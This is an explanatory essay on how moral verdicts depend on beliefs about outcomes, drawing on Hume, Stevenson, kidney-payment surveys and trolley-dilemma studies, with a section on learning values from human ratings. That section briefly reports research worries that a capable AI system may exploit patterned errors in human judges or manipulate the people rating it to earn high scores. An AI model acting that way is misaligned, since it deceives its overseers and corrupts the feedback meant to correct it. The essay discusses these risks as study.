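# How moral approval depends on knowing the consequences, and what this means for learning values from feedback

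## Moral verdicts, beliefs about outcomes, and values

People judge an act or a policy partly by what they expect it to cause, so their judgements can change when their expectations do. A woman might approve of giving coins to beggars because she thinks the coins relieve hardship. If she later becomes convinced that the practice mostly encourages idleness, she may stop approving of it, even though she cares about the poor as much as before. The case comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751, republished by Lumen Learning). Hume may have been wrong about beggars, but the woman's verdict depends on what she believes the coins do, whether or not she is right.

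A person's moral verdict, or approval, is her judgement that an act is right, acceptable or wrong, which a researcher can collect as a choice or a rating. Her outcome beliefs are what she thinks the act will lead to and how likely she thinks each result is. Her values are the weight she gives to outcomes and to moral rules when the facts are held fixed. A moral rule, such as "do not kill", is a requirement or prohibition that counts for or against an act apart from its results. A change in her verdict may reveal something about her values, correct a factual mistake, or do neither. Telling these cases apart matters both in ordinary argument and in training AI systems on human ratings, where engineers hope the ratings reflect what people value.

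### A simple approval score

A short formula keeps the parts separate:

approval score = (probability of the benefit × size of the benefit) − harm − weight of the moral rule broken

A person approves of the act when the score is above zero and disapproves when it is below. Suppose a doctor is considering telling a patient's brother about an inherited heart condition, against the patient's wishes. Timely treatment for the brother is a benefit of 5, the patient's distress is a harm of 1, and the rule of confidentiality has a weight of 2. An observer who thinks the treatment has an even chance of working gets 0.5 × 5 − 1 − 2 = −0.5, so she disapproves. If she learns that it works nine times in ten, she gets 0.9 × 5 − 1 − 2 = +1.5, so she approves. She approves whenever she thinks the probability that the treatment works is above 0.6.

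In this formula, the probability is a belief about outcomes and the rule weight is a value. The benefit and the harm combine both, since each depends on how much the observer thinks will happen (a belief) and how much it matters to her (a value). If she learned that the condition was milder than she had thought, the benefit might drop from 5 to 3. Even at a probability of 0.9, the score would then be −0.3, and she would disapprove again without having changed her values.

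A strict rule-follower has a rule weight that no benefit can outweigh. With a weight of 10, even a guaranteed benefit of 5 leaves the score at −6, so learning more about how well the treatment works won't change the verdict. Facts about whether the act breaks the rule still can, such as finding out that the patient gave consent. Hume made the same point about killing when he argued that nobody can call the killer criminal or innocent before finding out whether the dead man was the aggressor.

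An apparent rule weight can also be partly a belief about outcomes. Hume thought that single acts of justice often do immediate harm, but that society gains when people generally follow the rule. Someone might defend confidentiality because they think patients would otherwise stop talking to doctors. That is a belief about consequences, and evidence could change it. Rule weight, in the sense used here, is only the attachment to confidentiality that would remain if they learned that patients would keep talking anyway.

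The formula has no term for intention, fairness or who is affected, and it treats the harm as certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* recounts the philosopher's examples of how much such things matter. In one, a man's kindness to an elderly friend looks admirable until someone points out that he wants the inheritance, though the friend receives the same help either way. In another, a speaker attacks a tax bill because it would burden the poor heavily and make little difference to the rich, which is an objection to how the burden is distributed as well as to its total.

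### Four things that "understanding the consequences" can mean

Suppose a dam will supply a region with electricity and may flood a village. A resident of the region could know how likely the flood is and how likely the power station is to work as planned. She could also know how many homes would flood and how much cheaper electricity would become. Both kinds of knowledge, about the probabilities and about the size of the effects, enter the approval score directly.

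She could also know who is affected. People praise Hume's generous prince until it occurs to them that his generosity takes bread from the "honest and industrious" to benefit the idle. The praise can stop even if the amounts stay the same. In the case of the dam, the villagers who lose their homes might receive none of the electricity, and a resident could miss this even if she knew every total and probability.

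Finally, she could grasp vividly what the flood would be like for a family that loses its house. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as knowledge. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, reports that defenders of objective moral truth list a lack of imagination, along with bias and prejudice, among the shortcomings that distort moral opinion. On that view, a person who has never pictured the flooded house is missing something about the outcome. But a skilled campaigner can describe one family this vividly and mention everyone else only as a statistic. A vivid description seems to inform rather than merely sway if it is accurate and typical, and if the people on the other side of the decision are described as vividly. Vividness is the hardest of the four to handle in an experiment, because a film or a personal story supplies information and emotional pressure at once.

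### New facts, changed values, and influence

In the doctor example, the observer's rating could rise from −0.5 to +1.5 for any of three reasons. She may have learned that the treatment works nine times in ten. She may have stopped caring about confidentiality, which takes the rule weight from 2 to 0 and produces the same +1.5 with the probability still at 0.5. Or she may still disapprove, but have given a kind rating because the doctor is a friend and is standing next to her. This last case is influence, meaning a change of verdict caused by something other than better knowledge of the facts. We cannot tell from the rating alone which of the three happened, just as we cannot tell from two judges' equal ratings whether they had the same reasons.

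Hume thought moral approval needs both reason and sentiment. People use reason to work out what an act tends to produce, and a sentiment he called humanity makes them prefer useful results to harmful ones. He argued that reason alone could never produce approval, because a person who was indifferent to the end would be equally indifferent to the means. He also held that people should suspend judgement while any material fact is unknown, and he separated mistakes of fact from mistakes of right. Oedipus made a mistake of fact when he killed Laius, since knowing that Laius was his father would have changed how he saw the act. Nero's mistake was one of right, because he knew everything relevant when he killed his mother, Agrippina.

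Hume added that flattery and long practice in crime had hardened Nero. In that case influence had changed his values. The two causes can therefore overlap, because influence is one way that values change. People can also change their values through experience or reflection, without anyone influencing them.

Stevenson gave the distinction its best-known modern form. In his account, people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot all be true, and they disagree in attitude when they have wishes or feelings that cannot all be satisfied. In both cases, at least one side must want the conflict settled. Two medical researchers who both want to cure a disease may disagree about whether a treatment works, and a trial could settle the question. They may instead agree that two treatments would each cure a different disease but disagree about which to fund, and no trial of either treatment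 will settle that. Most real disputes contain both kinds of disagreement. A union and a company that argue over wages want different things, and they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen.

We often cannot tell from someone's behaviour whether their beliefs or their values explain it. Stevenson imagined an onlooker who sees a chess expert open weakly against a novice. The expert may believe the move is strong, or he may want to be kind to his opponent. The onlooker would need to see him play in other circumstances to decide which.

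Stevenson also distinguished two ways of changing someone's mind. One is giving reasons, which means making factual statements that the speaker expects to alter the hearer's attitude. The other is persuasion, in his narrow sense, which works through emotive words, metaphor, repetition or tone of voice rather than through the hearer's beliefs. This distinction is close to the one between new facts and influence, but the two treat false statements differently. Stevenson would count a false statement about the heart treatment as a reason, since he did not require reasons to be true. But a change of attitude that rests on that statement is influence, because the statement gives the hearer no better knowledge.

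Stevenson also claimed that moral disagreement is essentially disagreement in attitude, and that it may persist after people have agreed on all the facts. Brand Blanshard objected in 1949 that a person can go on judging an animal's suffering to be bad long after all feeling about it has faded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such objections as among the more serious ones to Stevenson's theory, but they don't undermine the practical distinction. Tersman points out that philosophers can agree that moral disputes often arise from disputes over ordinary facts, including consequences, whether they regard moral convictions as beliefs or as attitudes. His example is the death penalty, which people may support or oppose because of the effects they think permitting it has.

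How much disagreement would remain if everyone knew the facts is an empirical question, and the evidence is thin. Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi people in the 1950s, thought their basic attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways that beliefs about the facts could not explain. Later writers have made a similar case from the "culture of honor" in the American South, which permits harsh responses to small insults. Tersman notes that these writers present their conclusion as tentative, and critics reply that the people studied may not have reflected enough on their views. The answer matters a great deal to ideal observer theories, which identify the right act with the one a fully informed and impartial judge would approve.

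### How an AI system learns from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce what human judges rate highly. Engineers use it when they cannot write down a formula for success, for example, for how helpful an answer is or how well a household robot behaves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as a repeating loop. The system produces pairs of answers or courses of action, and a human judge picks the better one in each pair. A second program, the reward model, learns to score options so that its scores predict the judge's picks. Further training adjusts the system's policy, its way of choosing what to do, to earn higher scores. The judge then compares new pairs from the adjusted system.

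To turn picks into scores, most systems rely on the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of preferring option 1 to option 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two options. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring option more likely to be picked. In the doctor's case, if silence scores 0 and telling the brother has the observer's approval score, she would pick telling about 38% of the time when that score is −0.5 and about 82% when it is +1.5.

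Suppose the treatment works nine times in ten, but the judges believe it works half the time. The reward model will learn that telling is worse than silence, and the policy will learn to keep quiet even though the judges' own values favour speaking. More ratings from people who share the mistake will only reinforce it. The Bradley–Terry model allows for judges' errors, but it treats them as random, so that they even out over many comparisons, whereas a shared false belief pushes every rating the same way.

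A reward function scores states and actions by how good they are in themselves, and in learning from feedback it stands for the judge's values. A value function estimates the total reward still to come from a given state. It differs from a person's values because it also depends on which actions lead to which outcomes. A visit to the dentist has high value despite its low immediate reward, because it makes the following years better. A judge who rates the doctor's decision on the day it is made is estimating something like value, since most of what she cares about hasn't happened yet. The error occurs if the reward model treats her rating as a measure of how good telling is in itself, because the policy then learns her forecast along with her values.

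Judges can also go wrong by failing to notice a consequence. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a plan looks helpful but creates risks years later. In Xing's model, leaving aside habits such as a taste for familiar formats, the gap reflected in the judge's choices is the true gap multiplied by an attention factor. With a true gap of 4 and an attention factor of 0.1, the judge picks the better option about 60% of the time, the same as with a true gap of 0.4 and full attention. The reward model therefore scores a large hidden danger as a small difference in quality. With a tenth of the attention, a learner also needs on the order of a hundred times as many labels just to find out which option is better.

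The problem affects even honest and careful judges. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an evaluator who rewards an AI system for correctly reporting whether some computer code works. When the evaluator cannot observe the truth directly, the best policy is to reward answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. The paper proves that if the evaluator's errors follow a pattern the system can learn, a sufficiently capable system will generalise in undesirable ways. Greater capability makes the system better at finding the pattern. Kaufmann and colleagues list two related worries from the wider debate over RLHF, that a system may exploit errors in human judgement and that it may manipulate the person giving feedback so that high ratings become easier to earn.

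## How approval changes when people learn or assume different facts

In the doctor's case, an observer went from disapproving to approving after learning that the treatment usually works. *Sacred Values?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2015) tested whether learning how many transplants payment might bring would similarly change Americans' opinions about paying for organs. US law has prohibited such payments since 1984, and some opponents say that payment would be wrong whatever good it did.

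### Reading about the organ shortage

The economists recruited 3,417 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and randomly chose 1,573 of them to read a text of about 500 words on the kidney shortage. The others read nothing or a text about flu. Readers of the kidney text learned that 99,500 Americans were waiting for a kidney in 2013, that surgeons performed only about 16,900 kidney transplants that year, and that the average wait had grown from 2.9 to 4.7 years in a decade. They also read about possible remedies. Swaps between incompatible pairs of donors and patients supplied 3.5% of transplants. Presuming that everyone consents to donate after death unless they object would still leave a gap. Paying about $15,000 per kidney would, on one estimate, raise the number of transplants to roughly 23,000 a year.

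People may hide an opinion they think others find shameful, so the researchers never asked anyone directly. Half of each group saw four statements on unrelated matters, such as tax returns and gun laws, and reported only how many applied to them. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth statement, which supported regulated payments for organs. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the fifth statement. Among people who had not read the organ text, the averages were about 1.98 and 2.51, so about 53% supported payment. Among those who had read it, the averages were about 1.98 and 2.71, so about 73% supported payment.

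In the working paper, support for payment rose from 52.6% to 72.8%, or from 51.8% to 71.3% after adjusting for age, income, politics and other characteristics. Elias and colleagues report a rise from 52% to 71% in the published version. Counting statements in this way protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise, and the true rise could plausibly be anywhere between 8 and 33 points. The working paper also equates the rise with 38.5% of the original non-supporters changing their minds, but this figure appears to be the rise divided by the share of original supporters. Dividing by the 47.4% who did not support payment gives about 43%, assuming no original supporters changed their minds.

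Elias and colleagues checked in several ways whether readers were responding to the content of the text. Support was 51% among people who read about flu and 53% among people who read nothing, so careful reading alone had no effect. A question after the organ text directed some readers to the payment estimate and others to a different passage, but support did not differ meaningfully between the two groups. In a companion experiment, a general text about the benefits of markets did not significantly change support for organ payments. About nine in ten readers of the organ text found it reliable.

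The checks don't show which belief changed support. The text gave readers a larger estimate of the need and a reason to think that payment would meet some of it, but nobody recorded what they had believed beforehand. It did not address whether poor people would feel pressured to sell. In the terms of the dam example, readers learned about the size and probability of a benefit but very little about who would be harmed. A text about the sellers might have moved support the other way.

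The researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and two other banned practices. Some participants read that legalising indoor prostitution in one US state had greatly reduced sexual violence and certain sexually transmitted diseases. Support for legalisation was 63.4% without the text and 67.0% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Others read that legal slavery contracts might improve the lives of people who are already slaves in practice. Support was 4.4% without that text and 11.1% with it, which could also be due to chance.

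The data are too noisy to show that facts change people's views on organs but not on prostitution. After adjustment, the prostitution text had an effect of 0.2 points with a standard error of 9.4, so the results are consistent with a rise of 18 points. The gap between its effect and that of the organ text is about 19 points, with a standard error of about 11, so it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The results for subgroups are even less reliable. Men's support for legal prostitution was higher among those who had read the text (92% against 76%), while women's was lower (44% against 53%). Elias and colleagues suggest that the text may have led women to dwell on something they found repugnant. But the same method put men's support for slavery contracts at −1.2% without the text, an impossible figure that gives an idea of how inaccurate such estimates can be.

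### Assuming different numbers of transplants

A cleaner way to find out which belief matters is to ask the same person to assume different facts and judge again. The developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb used this method in 1991 to study informational assumptions, the factual beliefs behind a moral judgement, and Elliot Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Wainryb used it in another study that year. Suppose someone condemns an act because she thinks it injures people, but accepts it when an interviewer asks her to assume that it injures nobody. Her condemnation depended on her belief about injury. A change in her values is an unlikely explanation, because she had no reason to alter them between one question and the next.

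*Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) took this approach with 2,666 Americans who matched the adult population in sex, age, race and education. Everyone first read the same description of kidney disease, donation and the current law. The study then assigned each person one of eight systems for paying donors, which varied in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), the form (cash or a benefit such as tax credits or tuition vouchers) and the payer (a public agency or the patient receiving the kidney). Each person chose between this system and the present one five times. The first time, they assumed the new system would produce 19,000 transplants a year, which was about the current number and half of what patients needed. By the fifth, they assumed 38,000, enough for everyone. Each number was a stipulated outcome, a result that an experimenter tells participants to take as given.

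On average, 57% of people supported payment even when it produced no extra transplants, and about 70% did when it met the whole need. Their individual answers fell into five patterns:

| Pattern over the five choices | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Favoured payment every time | 46% |
| Opposed payment every time | 21% |
| Opposed it at first, then favoured it once the gain was large enough | 18% |
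| Favoured it at first, then opposed it as the gain grew | 4.5% |
| No consistent pattern | 11% |

These shares are the most direct available measure of how much moral verdicts depend on consequences, because each person judged the same policy five times while only the number of transplants changed. Between a fifth and a quarter of people changed their verdict with the number, and most of them moved towards approval. Almost 40% of those who switched to approval did so at the first increase, which was worth 14% of the total need, while 15% switched only when the system met the need completely. The share is larger among people who opposed payment at zero gain and answered consistently, nearly half of whom eventually approved.

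The small group that moved towards opposition could have been reasoning consistently. Someone who thinks each kidney sale is bad in itself might tolerate a few for the sake of a better system but object to thousands.

Elias and colleagues explain the patterns with a formula much like the approval score:

support score = attitude to the system's features + (weight per extra transplant × number of extra transplants)

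A person supports the new system when her score is zero or more. Suppose three people value transplants equally, each adding 1 unit to her score for every additional 10% of the need that the system meets. The first dislikes the idea of payment by 3 units, so she switches once the gain reaches 30%. The second dislikes it by 6 units and would need a gain of 60%, but the survey stopped at 50%, so she would answer no five times. The third likes the system by 1 unit and would answer yes five times. So we can't conclude that the 46% and the 21% are indifferent to consequences, and Elias and colleagues make the same point about both groups.

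The survey also varied only one consequence. A respondent could accept the stipulated number of transplants and still believe that payment would exploit the poor or favour rich patients. There is strong evidence that such concerns mattered. Support was about 15 points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did, while the amount and form of the payment made little difference. The researchers estimated that offsetting this drop would require an extra gain in transplants equal to 57% of the total need, which is more than the survey's whole range. The share who opposed payment every time ranged from 10% when an agency gave $30,000 in noncash benefits to 30% when the patient gave $100,000 in noncash benefits. So many people who would oppose payment by the patient regardless of the number of transplants might have accepted it if someone else had been paying.

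To find out why respondents supported or opposed the systems, the researchers asked about half of them to rate the present system and their assigned one on six principles, from −10 to +10. The principles were whether the system exploits donors, respects people's autonomy, unduly influences them, treats donors fairly, treats patients fairly and upholds human dignity. The number of transplants, the system's features and respondents' backgrounds accounted for 5% of the variation in support, and adding the ratings raised this to 30%. Worries about fairness to patients best explained the opposition to having patients pay.

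The ratings partly reflect things other than how much weight people give to moral rules. People who switched to supporting payment had substantially lower moral concerns when the number of transplants was high, while concerns hardly varied among people who never changed their answer. Perhaps those who switched thought that a system with enough kidneys for everyone really is fairer to patients, so a belief about outcomes affected their judgement of fairness. Or they may have decided that payment was acceptable and then rated it more favourably to match. We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right, and either would produce the strong correlation between ratings and support.

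Asking people to rate the principles also affected their support for payment. Each additional 10% of the need for transplants that was met raised support by 3.1 points among people who had not rated the principles and by 2.1 points among those who had. The raters were also slightly more likely to oppose payment every time (23% against 19%). They had no extra facts about transplants, so this part of the difference is influence in the sense used here, although the rating task may also have reminded people of values they really hold. Elias and colleagues consider the effect limited because support still rose with the number of transplants in both groups.

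The policies in the survey were hypothetical, so it ended with a choice involving real money. Respondents could earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that favours expanding the permitted compensation for donors. Of those who had opposed payment every time, 21% agreed, compared with 43% of the other respondents. The difference suggests that the opposition was sincere, although more than half of the others also turned the dollar down.

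The shares may also partly reflect the order of the numbers. Respondents always saw them in ascending order, which may have encouraged people to keep their answers consistent or to give way at some point. When the researchers showed each person in a separate sample just one number, average support rose at a similar rate, so the order doesn't seem to have distorted the average. The researchers couldn't confirm the individual patterns this way, because that requires several answers from the same person. Some respondents may also have doubted the numbers, which could have affected the shares too.

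The shares of people with settled opinions may well differ for other issues. Elias and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in which 261 people could tell the truth or lie about earnings. About 20% told the truth however much a lie would have paid, 18% never did, and 63% responded to the amount. People in that experiment stood to gain personally, whereas the kidney survey asked about benefits to strangers. The comparison still suggests that kidney payments may be a harder case than most, because unusually many people on each side have settled opinions.

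### Facts that are not about consequences

New facts can also change a moral judgment without changing any expected consequence. Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2020), in *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated*, showed 313 people a game in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to give another. Participants rated each decision on a scale from morally bad to morally good. They then learned how generous the receiver had been to someone else in an earlier round, which the giver had known all along, and rated the same decision again.

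The second rating differed from the first by an average of 17% of the scale's length, and in 22% of trials it crossed from good to bad or from bad to good. Some of the average difference is probably noise, because it counts small movements in both directions. But reversals were much more common than in the earlier studies that Andrejević and colleagues review, in which people judged a moral dilemma twice without learning anything new and reversed their verdicts in 1.2% to 4.8% of trials. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough.

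The receiver gets $2 from a $2 gift whether or not he has been mean to others. The participants changed their view of what he deserved. Anyone who assumed that new facts affect approval only by changing the results people expect would misread the second rating as a new prediction.

The experiment also shows unusually clearly how people's values differ, because the game is so simple that participants had hardly any facts left to disagree about once they knew both gifts. They still applied different ideas of fairness. Most approved of a giver who was more generous than the receiver had been, but 18% judged this to be bad on average. About a third thought it better to match the receiver's earlier gift than to exceed it.

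### Beliefs about who is vulnerable

Political disputes are a much harder test, because the two sides differ in many beliefs and loyalties at once. According to moral foundations theory, liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and purity. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, propose instead that both sides care about harm but disagree about who is especially vulnerable to it. They report twelve studies, which had more than 6,000 participants in total according to Buffalo Insights, a University at Buffalo School of Management publication.

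The psychologists grouped possible victims into four clusters: the environment, marginalised groups such as immigrants, powerful people such as police officers, and the divine. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, a summary of the studies by the journalist Dolan (2026), describes a survey of 932 people. Liberals rated the environment and marginalised groups as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. The two sides mostly agreed on the order of vulnerability. Even people at the conservative extreme thought immigrants were more vulnerable than chief executives, but they saw a much smaller gap than liberals did.

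In another survey, 400 people judged six cases, including students burning an American flag and border officers detaining illegal immigrants. People's ratings of how vulnerable the target was predicted their moral judgements better than their politics did. Another 484 people gave their positions on eight disputed issues, and vulnerability ratings predicted those positions even after controlling for moral foundations. On issues about the environment and marginalised groups, vulnerability ratings were a much stronger predictor than moral foundations. When 186 people chose between real charities, they tended to send money to the groups they had rated as vulnerable.

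Womick and colleagues conclude that assumptions about vulnerability explain the link between ideology and moral judgement, usually better than moral foundations do. "Explain" is meant statistically. Ideology predicts people's verdicts on the flag-burners, but less well among people who give the flag the same vulnerability rating, and that drop is the part of the link that vulnerability explains. The comparison with moral foundations doesn't show how large that part is, or how many people would change their verdicts if everyone agreed about who gets hurt.

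The same correlations could also arise if the moral verdict came first. Someone angry about flag-burning may call the flag vulnerable because she is angry, and people's values can also shape their factual beliefs in subtler ways. Loyalty to a group could produce both the factual belief and the verdict. A conservative who feels close to the police may see them as easily harmed and also condemn people who harm them. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, raised a similar doubt about moral foundations theory. They ran two experiments, with 958 people, to test whether the apparent differences between liberals' and conservatives' values come from attitudes to their own and the opposing political group.

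Thinking about a person's vulnerability can change a moral judgment. Womick and colleagues gave 506 people a story about a wealthy executive who refuses to give money to a homeless man. Dolan reports that participants who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable to harm judged his refusal less harshly, while those who wrote about the homeless man's vulnerability judged it more harshly. The researchers assigned the writing task at random, so the task caused the difference.

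However, the participants had learned nothing new. They had spent several minutes looking at the story from one man's side, which may have changed their estimate of how badly he could be hurt, how much they cared about him, or only how much attention they paid to him. The result is as much like the effect of the campaigner's vivid account of a single flooded family as the effect of learning a fact. It also comes from only one story, so it is little evidence of how much vulnerability explains the disagreement between liberals and conservatives on policing or immigration.

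Some of these assumptions are not clearly factual. We could learn from crime statistics how often immigrants and police officers are attacked, but no statistics could measure how vulnerable God or a flag is. And a person who calls a group vulnerable may partly mean that others ought to protect it, which is a moral judgment.

### Is most moral disagreement factual?

A fact can change many people's moral verdicts without bringing the two sides of a disagreement any closer together. This is a reason to doubt that most moral disagreement would fade if people agreed on the facts, although Tersman's example of the death penalty makes that plausible. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, a co-author of the vulnerability studies, implied that it would when she told Buffalo Insights that "we all care about protecting the vulnerable from harm" and differ in our assumptions about who is likely to become a victim.

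The kidney survey shows that assuming different facts can change many people's verdicts without removing much of the disagreement between them. A simple measure of disagreement is the chance that two people picked at random give opposite verdicts, which can't be higher than about 50%. When people assumed that the entire need for kidneys would be met, nearly one in five changed their minds and support rose from 57% to 70%, but the chance of disagreement fell only from 49% to 42%. If support had started at 30%, the same rise of 13 points would have increased the disagreement. It also matters less here what people assumed than that they all assumed the same thing. At each of the five levels, everyone was judging on the same number of transplants, and disagreement was still close to its maximum.

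Two-thirds of the respondents gave the same verdict at every level, and more of them supported payment than opposed it. Someone who supports payment even when it saves no additional lives is disregarding the number of lives saved just as much as someone who opposes it when it would save thousands. The supporter may think donors deserve something for the risk they take.

The remaining disagreement may still be partly about facts, because people who accepted the same number of transplants could hold different beliefs about poverty, pressure and the quality of donated kidneys. The effect of having an agency pay suggests that some of the opposition rested on expectations about who would get the organs. Agreement on every relevant fact would presumably have narrowed the split further, but nobody has measured by how much. The best evidence that some disagreement would remain comes from the sharing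 game, where people had almost nothing else to learn and still applied different standards.

The people who opposed payment every time probably had different reasons. Some seem to be strict rule-followers. Elias and colleagues asked respondents whether someone in a sunken submarine should open a hatch if this would kill one crew member and save the rest, and people who rejected the sacrifice were more likely to oppose payment at every level. Others may have wanted a larger gain than the survey offered, or may expect brokers to prey on people in debt. In *The Economic and Moral Foundations of Americans' Attitudes toward Paying Kidney Donors*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) recommend pilot schemes so that the public can form better informed preferences. To address the worry about debt, a pilot would need to record who sold a kidney and why,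 as well as the number of transplants.

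## When people do not believe the stated consequences

The kidney survey asked people to assume a certain number of transplants, and its results are easy to interpret only if they did. Psychologists face the same problem with sacrificial dilemmas, which are invented cases where killing one person saves several others. In the switch case, someone can divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man.

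Researchers usually infer that the difference comes from people's values, since the outcomes are the same. Perhaps people object more strongly to killing with their own hands, or to using a person's body as a tool. Many researchers also treat each acceptance as a sign of cost-benefit reasoning, choosing the act with the best expected results even if it breaks a moral rule, and each refusal as a sign of following the rule. Both inferences assume that participants believe the story. Someone who doubts that a man's body would stop a trolley may refuse to push him because she expects that pushing him would leave six people dead instead of one.

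### What people expect to happen

*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 people. Even when participants were told explicitly that an action would have a particular result, they substituted their own estimates of how likely it was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. The researchers warn that a feature such as intention, which looks purely moral, may affect judgements partly by changing how likely an outcome seems.

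In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) measured such estimates in two dilemmas of their own. In the car dilemma, a truck driver can hit a bystander to avoid knocking a car with five passengers off a cliff. In the hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent person over a cliff. Only the hostage dilemma involves physical contact with the victim, as the footbridge case does.

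In the larger of the two experiments, the instructions told 401 participants who would live and who would die. Participants still gave the five passengers only about a 74% chance of surviving if the driver hit the bystander. They gave the hostages about a 40% chance if the participant obeyed the gangster, perhaps because few people would trust him to keep his word. Among those who had to choose between the two original options, 73% thought it morally better to kill the one person in the car dilemma, compared with 41% in the hostage dilemma.

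These beliefs also predicted individual verdicts. When a participant's estimate of the five people's chance of surviving was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between people), the odds of choosing to kill were about 2.2 times as high, equivalent to going from a 50% chance of choosing it to 69%. A similar increase in the belief that the one person would die roughly halved the odds.

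People who had already refused to kill might have lowered their estimates of the chance that killing would work, to justify the refusal. Shou and Song asked some participants for probabilities before the verdict, and offered others a third option in which nobody died, so that they had no killing or refusal to defend. The average estimates hardly changed, so people were probably not just justifying a choice they had already made. However, someone who recoils from pushing a person may also doubt from the start that it would work.

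The classic dilemmas produced a smaller difference in beliefs. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 84 people 18 dilemmas, including these two:

| Average answer | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the five survive if the one is killed | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| Chance that the one dies if killed | 80.3% | 86.4% |
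| Chance that the five die otherwise | 77.1% | 74.5% |
| Chance that the one survives otherwise | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Share who thought killing morally better | 55% | 24% |

The dilemmas described what "will" happen, but across all 18, only 13.6% of answers gave the five people a 100% chance of surviving. The odds of choosing to kill were twice as high when this estimate was one standard deviation higher, and 2.5 times as high when the belief that the five would otherwise die was one standard deviation stronger.

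People doubt the stated consequences partly because they also use the word "will" for things they merely expect. In a second experiment with 272 people, Shou and colleagues told half that the outcomes "will" happen and the other half that each had a "100%" chance. The numerical wording raised the share choosing to kill in all seven dilemmas for which they list results, by 4 to 14 percentage points. In the footbridge case, it rose from 35.5% to 43.3%. Seeing a number may also encourage people to calculate, so the wording could have affected how they reasoned as well as what they believed.

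### How much of the gap remains

A person can give opposite verdicts in the two classic dilemmas even if her values are the same in both. Suppose she counts each life as 1, gives the rule against killing a weight of 3, and believes the average estimates of the five people's chance of survival. Her approval score for the switch is 0.836 × 5 − 1 − 3 = 0.18, so she approves. For the footbridge it is 0.685 × 5 − 1 − 3 = −0.58, so she disapproves. She gives opposite verdicts only if her rule weight is between about 2.4 and 3.2. Anyone with a lower weight would approve of both killings, and anyone with a higher one would reject both. The difference in average beliefs could therefore explain the whole gap in verdicts only if many people had weights in that narrow range.

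Studies that adjust for beliefs have mixed results. In Shou and Song's first experiment, with 112 people, choices still differed clearly between dilemmas among people with the same beliefs. In their second, the remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.099), though it may not have been zero. If their model codes the dilemmas as their other analyses do, it implies that a person with average beliefs would have chosen to kill about 65% of the time in the car dilemma and 52% in the hostage dilemma. Adjusting for beliefs would then shrink the gap from 32 percentage points to about 13, but this estimate is imprecise.

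In the study of 18 dilemmas, beliefs explained much less of the gap. Participants chose to kill in 34% of cases in the nine "personal" dilemmas, which were like the footbridge, and in 56% of cases in the other nine. For a typical participant with average beliefs, the model's estimates are 28% and 57%. These estimates aren't strictly comparable with the raw shares, but they show no narrowing of the gap. Beliefs can therefore help predict which people will accept a killing without explaining much of why people accept it more often in one kind of dilemma than in another.

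The "100%" wording supports the same conclusion. The gap between the switch and footbridge cases was 43 points when participants were told the outcomes "will" happen and 39 points when they were told the outcomes had a 100% chance of happening. Some participants may also have doubted the stated 100%, so this comparison doesn't fully equalise their beliefs.

Counting expected survivors also helps test whether people's beliefs could explain their refusals. Shou and Song report that almost everyone who refused to kill still expected a better result from killing. However, their printed formula for the expected result of refusing subtracts the chance that the five survive anyway, instead of adding it. With the average beliefs in the hostage dilemma, a direct count gives about 2.1 expected survivors from killing and 2.0 from refusing. These are nearly equal, so many people who refused there could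 have been trying to save the most people. In the footbridge case, the count is 3.6 from pushing and 2.1 from refusing. Someone with average beliefs who cared only about the number of survivors would have pushed, but only 24% of participants preferred that option.

How much plausibility matters may also depend on whether people are asked what they would do or what is appropriate. Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, gave 334 French students three dilemmas, including the footbridge, either with the usual background story or as bare questions. The story made students more willing to say they would sacrifice the one person, partly because it made the action seem more plausible, but it did not change how appropriate they thought the sacrifice was.

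### Changing the odds and the number of lives

Moral rules could explain any part of the gap that beliefs don't, but most people don't seem to treat those rules as absolute. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which a man can save people from a terrorist attack only by killing bystanders. Most participants were confident that he should not kill 99 people to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. The ratio seemed to matter more than the number of extra lives saved, because average answers were nearly identical for killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200.

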